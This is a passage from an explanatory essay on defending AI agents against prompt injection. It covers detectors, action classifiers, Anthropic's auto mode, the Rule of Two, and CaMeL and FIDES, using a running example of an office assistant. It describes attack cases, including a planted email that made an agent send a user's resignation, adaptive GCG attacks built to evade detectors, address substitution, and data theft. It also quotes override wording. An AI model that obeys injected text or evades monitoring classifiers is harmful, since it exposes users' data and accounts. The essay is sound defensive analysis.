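The application can also ask Dana, but people who see many such questions stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement,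 but the rate is low enough to suggest that operators should save such questions for rare cases.

### Small trained classifiers

The detectors that need the least compute are small classifiers trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 has 86 million weights and takes about 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics card. A version with 22 million weights takes about 19 milliseconds. Both versions only give a passage a score and cannot write text or carry out instructions.

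PromptGuard receives the email without Dana's request. The first version was meant to flag any text that might redirect an agent, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it flagged too much harmless text because it had no information about what the user wanted. They narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to disregard earlier instructions or imitating its role markers. This reduced false alarms, but PromptGuard 2 is not designed to catch attacks like the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary office mail.

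### A second language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can judge a wider range of text, and the operator only has to describe the job in a prompt. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) compared a single judge with a courtroom in which one model argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and gives a verdict. The paper tested both designs on three small models, using about 5,000 attack emails from a public competition and 330 harmless prompts containing words that tend to trigger detectors.

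| Model | Attacks caught: single judge | Attacks caught: CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged: single judge | Harmless prompts flagged: CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The courtroom reduced false alarms for two of the models, but it missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski, who tested only static attacks, conclude that the single judge was the better detector overall. The choice of model mattered more than the design, since a single judge caught anywhere from 17% to 96% of the attacks depending on the model.

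A language model used as a judge can also take several seconds to return a verdict on a local machine, and running a second large model roughly doubles the memory the system needs.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives a spare language model the suspect text, such as an email, and checks whether the text overrides the model's instructions. The detector picks a random string, the secret key, and tells the spare model to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the email. The email passes if the model repeats the key, and the detector flags it if the model does something else, such as replying about invoices.

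Ordinary models are not ideal for this, because they may ignore an injection that the protected model would follow. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the spare model to be easier to hijack. Call this model g, the key k, the instruction to repeat it s, a clean text x, and a text with an injection x′. The loss ℓ(k, g(s, x)) is −log of the probability that g answers with the key. Training adjusts g to minimise the following quantity, averaged over many texts:

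−ℓ(k, g(s, x′)) + β · ℓ(k, g(s, x))

The constant β sets the weight given to the clean texts. For example, suppose g repeats the key with a probability of 90% on the clean email and 50% on the injected one. The losses are about 0.1 and 0.7, so with β at 1 the total is about −0.6. If training lowers the probability on the injected email to 0.25% and doesn't change the other, the total falls to about −5.9, and the detector will almost always flag the injected email.

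The researchers also trained g on attacks designed to evade it. In each round, an automated search looks for wording that maximises

−ℓ(k, g(s, x′)) − α · ℓ(y, f(t, x′))

Here f is the protected model, t is the developer's instruction, y is the output the attacker wants, and α balances the two terms. The first rewards text that g ignores, and the second rewards text that f obeys. The search method is GCG, which often succeeded against StruQ. Training then updates g on the attacks from each round before the next begins. Text that controls f but has no effect on g is hard to find, because g follows almost any instruction.

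In tests on seven language tasks, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks from existing methods. It was less effective when the attacker wanted the model to do its original task wrongly, such as getting a spam filter to pass spam, because such text may contain no instruction for g to follow. False alarms were measured on clean texts from tasks such as grammar correction and sentiment analysis, in which requests are probably rare. Dana's mail is full of requests from colleagues, and g might follow those as readily as an attack.

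### Activation probes

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe learns which patterns in the protected model's activations accompany an injection. TaskTracker, from *Get my drift?* (2024), compares the activations before and after the model reads the outside text. In Dana's case, it would subtract the activations that follow her request from those that follow the email. A linear classifier then multiplies each difference by a learned weight and adds the results to give a score. Such a classifier takes little compute to train. It still worked well when the injection was a second question about the same paragraph the user had asked about, which a filter that searches for suspicious wording would not flag.

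*DriftNet* (2026) describes another design, BASIS, whose probes separate the injections a model would resist from those that would succeed. The system refuses only the second group, which should spare users many alarms about attacks the model would have ignored.

High test scores for probes can be misleading. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that a probe may learn to recognise the kind of conversation in which its training injections appeared. The paper recommends adding closely matched harmless examples to the training data. TaskTracker has some protection because it takes both of its readings from the same conversation.

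A probe of this kind needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't build their own. Anthropic also calls its detectors for tool results "probes", but the name alone is not enough to show that they read activations.

### Checks on outgoing actions

If Dana's assistant tries to send invoices to an outside address, the attempt is suspicious even if the email looked innocent. AlignmentCheck, part of the same Meta framework as PromptGuard, has a large language model judge whether a proposed action serves the user's request, given the agent's earlier steps and reasoning. In one recorded run, a user had asked for feedback on two named websites, and AlignmentCheck flagged the agent for fetching a third. Each check in that run took 0.9 to 1.5 seconds. On Meta's own benchmark, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of hijackings and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases using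 Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model. Smaller models raised far more false alarms.

An action check can't catch harm that comes only from what the model writes. If the grey line only made Dana's summary misleading, there would be no suspicious tool call to inspect.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers often summarise a detector's quality with its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good performance at the threshold an operator will use. In Meta's tests on English jailbreaks, the first PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger PromptGuard 2 model had 0.98, which makes the older version look slightly better. But with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. The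 first version gave a small share of harmless prompts higher scores than most attacks, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those prompts let most attacks through.

The best threshold also depends on what the operator does with flagged content. If the operator blocks flagged emails, false alarms need to be very rare, because each one keeps a legitimate email from a user. The threshold can be lower if the operator only adds a warning, although too many needless warnings may lead the model to start ignoring legitimate requests.

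### Advantages of keeping the detector separate

Improving a model's own resistance takes another round of training, after which the developer has to check that nothing else has got worse. An operator can update a separate detector without retraining the model or repeating those checks. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find attacks that Anthropic's action classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

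The same detector can also protect several models. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that new safeguards in its Chrome extension made every Claude model substantially safer. DataSentinel worked when it protected a different model from the one used in its training. This is useful to a company that runs models from several developers, since some of those models may have little trained resistance. Activation probes are an exception because developers have to fit them to each model.

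Detectors also alert staff to attacks, whereas a model that ignores an injection may finish its task without anyone learning of the attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that real attackers, unlike those in its tests, risk detection each time they try again. Even a weak detector helps. If it flags one attack in five, and each result is independent, the chance that twenty attempts all go unnoticed is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Security staff still have to separate real alerts from false ones, but attacks in the same campaign often share wording, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were copies. Attackers who can get a private copy of the software can practise on it without triggering these alerts.

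The most important argument is that the detector and the model may fail on different inputs. An attack gets past both only if the detector misses it and the model follows it. Suppose the detector misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 1%. If the failures are unrelated, 0.1% of attacks get past both. If the detector misses every attack that the model would follow, 1% get past both, the same as with no detector.

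Meta's two components, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, missed few of the same attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues applied them to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten older models, in which 17.6% of attacks had succeeded. PromptGuard 2 alone would have reduced this to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. If their failures had been unrelated, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%. Using both also reduced the share of tasks the agents finished from 47.7% to 42.7%. The test provides little evidence about whether a detector and a well-trained model would share as few failures.

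### Anthropic's two layers

Anthropic combines a detector with an action check in auto mode, which lets an agent work without asking the user to approve each step. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on most paid plans for Claude Code, its coding agent, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. A probe scans each tool result, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning but doesn't block the text. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier built on another Claude model decides whether to allow it. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the classifier.

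The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The application removes all tool results, so an attacker can't address the classifier directly. For example, a file might contain an instruction to upload a project's passwords to an outside address for checking. The classifier never receives the file, but it receives the upload command, which nothing in the user's messages authorises. But the classifier can't always tell where a detail in a tool call came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

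The application also removes the agent's own explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Meta kept the explanations for AlignmentCheck, reasoning that hijacked agents often state openly that they are following a website's instructions. When Anthropic tried including both explanations and tool results, its classifier became worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

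The classifier has two stages, which ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4%. But the slower stage also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user has to step in.

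In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. Anthropic is more cautious in its engineering post, where it accepts that an injection that takes over the agent has some chance of getting past the action classifier too. The attack is still difficult, because the text has to get past the probe and get the model to follow it, and the resulting action has to look like something the user wanted.

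### The detector also reads the attacker's text

The main objection to detectors is that they are also models reading text the attacker wrote, and Marco Buono's example fooled one this way in 2022. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target their detector, AlignmentCheck, along with the agent. They keep raw tool results away from it and scan its input with PromptGuard, but it still reads the agent's reasoning, which could repeat the attacker's words.

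Supporters reply that a detector has a narrower task and can't act. Dana's assistant must judge every request in her mail and has the tools to carry it out, while a detector only returns a score or a verdict. A small classifier like PromptGuard doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't order it to pass an email and has to find wording that it scores as harmless. If the attacker succeeds, the email goes to the model, which may still ignore the injected instructions.

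This is a good reply, but a narrow task also has disadvantages. The detector often runs without the user's request, and a small one may perform poorly on unfamiliar text. The smaller PromptGuard 2 had an AUC of 0.995 on English prompts and 0.942 on translated ones. An attacker can also trigger a detector on purpose. If Dana's application blocks flagged documents, anyone who can add a line to a shared file can stop her assistant from reading it.

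The reply also assumes that the operator hasn't removed another safeguard because of the detector. Auto mode replaces the user's approval, so when both layers miss an attack, nobody is left to refuse the action. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for anyone who was checking every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

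## The case for limiting what untrusted text can do

Trained resistance and detectors both fail sometimes, so many security researchers conclude that an agent's safety should rest on limits in ordinary code, which still hold when an attack fools the model. For example, if the application allows Dana's assistant to send mail only to her colleagues, no instruction in the caterer's email can make it send mail to anyone else.

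Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products whose makers say they catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Such a product may still be worth running, but he would not rely on it to keep an agent safe. Fixed rules can do better on narrow tasks. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report that a hard-coded filter on a chatbot's replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

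### Planning for attacks that succeed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in its December 2025 post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In it, David C tells developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He prefers limiting the system's actions with ordinary software to concentrating on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The caterer has no right to search Dana's mailbox, so an assistant reading the caterer's email shouldn't be able to either. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

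OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post about its browser agent, also calls a complete solution to prompt injection unlikely and compares the problem to online scams. In one attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and its main response was more training against new attacks.

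Three months later, OpenAI put more emphasis on limits. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds rather than relying on the worker to spot every lie. According to the post, the most effective attacks now resemble this kind of deception, and products that screen incoming text usually miss them.

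OpenAI still says that training stops most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT. For the rest, it built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for businesses, says that a valid login may let an agent into a system without settling what the agent is allowed to do there. OpenAI sells agents whose appeal depends on broad access to people's accounts, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

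### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta identifies agents at risk of one kind of harm, data theft. These agents have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Many tools provide a way to send data out, because an agent that can load an image or display a link can put stolen data in the web address, as happened in EchoLeak.

A single tool can also supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws quickly by blocking the route for sending data out. But when a user combines tools from several vendors, no vendor is protecting the combination, and Willison advises avoiding having all three at once.

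Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person supervising it, or some other reliable check on its actions.

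Dana's assistant has all three, because it reads outside email, searches her mailbox and sends messages. Her company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes the untrusted channel but might exclude the caterer. Taking away its access to her mailbox would make the assistant nearly useless. The company could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or have Dana approve each draft, which is probably the least disruptive choice. Meta allows an agent to change which of the three it has partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

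These tests are easy to apply but crude. They cover everything an agent could do in a session, whether or not untrusted text influenced a particular action, so they also rule out many harmless tasks.

### Choosing actions before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. All six designs give up some flexibility.

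In the strictest design, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so nothing it fetches can influence its next action. A customer-service bot built this way might send people a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings.

A plan-then-execute agent commits to its tool calls before it receives any results. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

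The map-reduce design gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer. For example, to collect this month's invoices, one model reads each file and answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is an invoice, and another model emails the matching files to the accounts department. Text in a malicious file can get that file included, but it can't retrieve other files or change where the files are sent.

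Context minimisation deals with direct injection. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's bot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The bot turns the request into a database query, and the application deletes the customer's message before the bot writes its reply.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, suits a wider range of tasks. A privileged model takes the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the application stores the summary under a name such as $summary. The privileged model can then have the application display $summary without reading the contents itself.

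The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit them can replace Bob's address with their own. The privileged model then sends them the document.

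### One email task in CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich identified this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and tracks the data as the program runs (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find the address for dietary forms in the caterer's latest email and send the staff allergy list there. The privileged model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, which might look roughly like this:

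```
email = get_latest_email("caterer")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the address for dietary forms", email,
    answer_type=EmailAddress)
allergies = get_file("staff allergies")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=allergies)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program step by step:

1. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities.
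2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only something in the form of an email address.
3. It marks the address as untrusted too, because the address came from an untrusted email.
4. It fetches the allergy list, which has its own tags.
5. Before sending anything, it checks the policy for outgoing mail, which in this case requires a trusted recipient. If the address is on the company's list of suppliers, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks Dana.

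If an attacker uses the grey line in the caterer's email to request Dana's invoices, the attack fails because the program has no step that opens invoices. The quarantined model can't add one, even if the injection completely controls its output. A cleverer attacker would supply a false address for the dietary forms. The quarantined model might well return that address, and the plain dual-model pattern would then send the allergy list to the attacker. CaMeL would stop at the policy check because the address came from an untrusted email and isn't on the list of allowed addresses.

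But Dana then makes the final decision, and an unfamiliar address for dietary forms might look reasonable to her. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, few testers refused a clearly dangerous command. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people tire of approving actions, and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison shares this worry and hopes for a version with sensible default policies and a clear interface.

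The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive Dana's request but none of her email.

### Labels and permitted readers in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks where data came from. Every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people who could read every part may read the result. For example, if Dana and her accountant may read the invoices, and Dana and the caterer may read the caterer's email, only Dana may read a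 summary of both.

FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. A consequential action, such as deleting a file, can go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A message can go out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The operator can also set separate rules for different parts of a call. For example, an operator might require the choice of recipient to be trusted but allow the message body to include text from the web.

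CaMeL writes its whole program at the start, while FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes. FIDES hides untrusted results in named variables, as in the dual-model pattern. The model can read a variable if it needs to, but FIDES then treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions.

The model can also send a quarantined model a question with only a few possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might allow this much outside influence on a consequential action. An assistant could then book a room if the caterer's email confirms Thursday. A malicious email could cause a needless booking, but it couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

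### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers wrote in 2025 that their system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Newer tests support its security. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most attack success rates against the two defences were below 3%, whereas attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded up to 50% of the time. The protected agents finished between 26% and 67% of harmless tasks, depending on the model and defence.

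How many tasks CaMeL finishes also depends on how strictly it enforces its policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of finished tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the share it finished. Without the checks, an attacker can still substitute a false address, so completion rates measured without them overstate how useful the secure system is.

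The policy checks are also essential to FIDES. In the 2025 tests, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when suitable policies were on, but every design, including FIDES, let some attacks through when they were off. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program leaves it alone, even though an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low. The policy check would then let the program send an email that depends on the variable. The caterer couldn't get such code into Dana's program by email, because the privileged model never reads the message, but Dana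 might paste hostile text into her own request. The second gap is in how CaMeL retries failed programs, which happens outside the interpreter. An attacker who can observe which attempts the policy blocks may be able to recover a secret one bit at a time.

Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow information wherever it goes. RANDORI, an agent written in this language, resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. With its checks always on, it finished about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. This is an improvement, although the results cover only one of AgentDojo's four areas.

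*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports a less favourable result. It tested a simplified check based on CaMeL on agents that run shell commands, and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. Progent, another system that restricts an agent's privileges, did no better, and reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Model-level training was the only one of these added defences that measurably improved security. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to its own adaptations, which left out most of CaMeL's design. Still, a team that adds one policy check to an existing agent shouldn't expect CaMeL's results.

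### The cost in usefulness

People often want an agent to decide what to do based on what it reads. If Dana asks her assistant to complete today's items in her to-do app, no program written in advance can list the right tool calls, because they depend on the items. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the items say. FIDES can read the list, but then its policies block the consequential actions that many items require. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that policies like these have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

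Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair. Benchmarks let an undefended agent take any action without approval, but many real agents ask the user before doing anything consequential. A system that tracks provenance has to ask only when an action breaks a policy. On AgentDojo, basic tracking cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. This is a good argument for tracking in agents that would otherwise ask constantly, but it is weaker for products that let a classifier approve most actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

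The same researchers built PRUDENTIA, which improves on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and reduced the number of approvals overall by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email contains ten things to do, Dana can mark it as trusted and let the assistant do them all, where FIDES might have asked her ten times. However, her approval also covers the grey line, even if she doesn't notice it.

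Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond to the objection by advising developers to build agents for particular jobs, because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. This is sensible for a company that wants to sort invoices or answer questions about orders. It offers less to people who want one assistant for everything, which is the product the large AI companies are trying to sell.

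### Attacks these limits leave open

Provenance tracking can't protect Dana's original request for a summary of the caterer's email. The quarantined model has to read the email, including the grey line, and its summary may praise the lemon cake. Showing the summary to Dana breaks no policy, because she asked for it. The application could label the text as coming from an outsider, but it can't check whether the summary is accurate. Meta accepts the same limit for its Rule of Two, which doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response.

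Misleading text can also cause harm through the person who reads it. In the calendar example, the email goes to the right boss but may contain a false schedule. Limiting a quarantined model to answering yes or no doesn't help if the attacker only needs one of those answers. David C describes a recruitment system that checks whether CVs meet the employer's requirements, and a candidate who hides an instruction to approve the application. The model can still follow that instruction by answering yes.

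Some information can leak even when every tool call follows the policy. FIDES controls the data that goes into each call, but someone who can observe the calls may be able to infer part of a secret from their order. Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately because closing it would rule out too many ordinary tasks. Using several agents can create another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an email agent whose planning model reads an injected instruction directly, which separating the two models was meant to prevent.

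Ordinary code also enforces only the rules people write for it. In EchoLeak, mistakes in two such controls let the data out. Engineers can fix such mistakes once they find them, but no policy on tool calls can ensure that a summary is truthful. The remaining defences against false content are the quarantined model's own resistance, a detector that reads the text, and a person who checks the original.

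## The case that no detector is needed without an untrusted channel

Trained resistance, detectors and limits on tools all deal with text that an outsider puts in front of the model, but in some systems outsiders may have no way to do that. Suppose Dana's company runs a second assistant, which answers questions about expenses and leave from the staff handbook. The assistant can also look up staff records and email them to the payroll firm. The human resources manager writes the handbook and only employees can use the assistant, so the caterer seems to have nowhere to put a grey line. If no outsider can get text to the model, a detector would have nothing to find, even if the model would obey any instruction it read.

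### The argument

1. Prompt injection requires text from someone without authority over the system.
2. In this deployment, every token in the context window comes from someone with authority over the system, or from the model's own work on such text.
3. A detector therefore has no injections to find.
4. Running a detector still costs money, adds delay and raises false alarms.

So the company is better off without the detector.

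The usual definition of prompt injection requires an outsider. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the attack to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and notes that early AI systems were conversations between one user and one AI. In a passage that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, Willison wrote that an attack isn't prompt injection unless an application joins trusted and untrusted strings. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, goes further by assuming that the application tells the agent which parts of its input to trust, and leaves out cases where the agent has to work this out.

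Several writers come close to concluding that no detector is needed without an untrusted channel. Bits and Bobs' *A rule of thumb for when prompt injection might be a problem* (2024) advises that injection isn't much of a worry if data comes only from the user or a trusted component. Aptible, a vendor writing about healthcare software, rates direct injection as a low threat for internal tools that take input only from authenticated staff. Meta gives the most demanding example, a hypothetical coding agent that can change a company's live systems without a person approving each step. Meta's Rule of Two allows this if the company keeps untrustworthy text out of the agent's context window. These are all statements about risk, and concluding that the detector can be left out goes a step further. Meta still recommends several layers of defence where the risk is highest.

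The definition also leaves out accidental harm. Lecture slides from UT Austin list stale files among the sources that can steer an agent, and mention accidents as well as attackers. If an old handbook page names a payroll firm that the company no longer uses, the assistant might send that firm staff records even though there was no attack. A detector probably wouldn't help, since the page would look like all the others.

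A handbook is also a bad place to run a detector, because it consists largely of instructions and, with no attacks to catch, every alarm would be false. Akinrele and Gowda describe a benchmark of harmless prompts on which detectors raised false alarms over words such as "ignore" and "system". Suppose the handbook tells staff to ignore the mileage box and send taxi receipts to accounts. If the detector blocks that page, Dana can't find out how to claim for her taxi. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) counts it as a failure in its own right when a defence suppresses instruction-like text that the task needs as data.

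Detectors also complicate the surrounding software. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes a system with separate protections where agents connect to external data, internal data, models, and each other. Someone has to maintain each of these protections, and each filter has to run quickly to avoid delaying the user.

### Expected loss as a product

The reasoning is easier to check as arithmetic. For one task, such as answering one question, the expected loss from prompt injection is

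E = a × m × s × L

- a is the chance that an attacker's text reaches the context window.
- m is the chance that the model acts on the text once it is there.
- s is the chance that nothing stops the resulting action.
- L is the average loss when an attack succeeds.

Each chance assumes that the previous steps have happened, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Now add a detector that costs c per task and catches a share d of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its net value per task is

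V = d × a × m × s × L − c

If a is zero, V is −c whatever the other numbers are. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests defences assuming an attacker has completely taken over the model, which then obeys every injection. In that case m is 1, but the product is still zero if there is no injection to obey. Better detection doesn't help, because d is also multiplied by zero.

Setting m, s or L to zero would also make the detector worthless. In OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT, an attacker similarly needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. An operator may find it easier to be sure about the source than the sink, because it can list where text comes from but not everything a model might do.

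Published attack rates measure what happens after the text arrives. Anthropic chose the environments for its browser tests so that the model always views the attack, which sets a to 1. OpenAI describes a malicious email from 2025 that worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to read all of the day's emails and check every source about a new-employee process. That figure doesn't include the chance that a stranger's email arrives on a day when the user makes such a request.

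The value of m depends on the task as well as the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 58.3% of the messaging tests and 19.0% of the banking tests, but in none of the office tests. The researchers suspected a fault in their setup, so they examined an office run in which the user had asked for a summary of a day's appointments. The model had received the injection but only answered the user's question. They suggest that a small model asked to read and summarise tends to do only that, whereas in banking and messaging it is already taking actions and can easily take one more.

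They then added Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules and so mainly lowers s. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of user tasks the agent finished under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. An operator that can keep attackers' text out also avoids this drop in completed tasks.

### The same assistant with and without web search

Suppose the company is considering adding web search to its handbook assistant, which uses a weak model that follows half of the injections it reads. The figures in this example are invented.

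| | Handbook only | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attacker text arrives in a task (a) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the model acts on it (m) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that nothing stops the action (s) | 40% | 40% |
| Loss from a successful attack (L) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $0 | $0.40 |
| Saving from a detector that catches 80% | $0 | $0.32 |
| Cost of the detector per task | $0.05 | $0.05 |
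| Net value of the detector per task | −$0.05 | +$0.27 |

If staff give the assistant 50,000 tasks a year, the version with web search encounters five attacks, follows two or three of them, and causes one $20,000 loss on average. The detector is worth $13,500 a year on that version but wastes $2,500 on the handbook-only version.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a rough guess. The search of Common Crawl found injections on about eight pages in a million, so an assistant that read ten random pages per task would meet one in roughly 12,500 tasks. Most of those injections were pranks or notices to automated readers, so the guess is too high for random pages. It could be far too low if someone plants a page where this company's assistant is likely to look.

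Web search would probably raise s as well, because an injection could make the assistant put staff records in a search term or web address.

The model is the same in both columns, so its weakness doesn't determine whether the company needs a detector. In this example, that depends on whether the zero in the first row is correct.

### Records that outsiders wrote

A company may count everything on its own servers as its own text. In 2025 the security company Noma showed how this can go wrong with ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, an agent-building platform from the business-software company Salesforce. Salesforce customers can put a form on their websites that sends enquiries straight into their customer database. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, outsiders such as conference attendees fill in the form.

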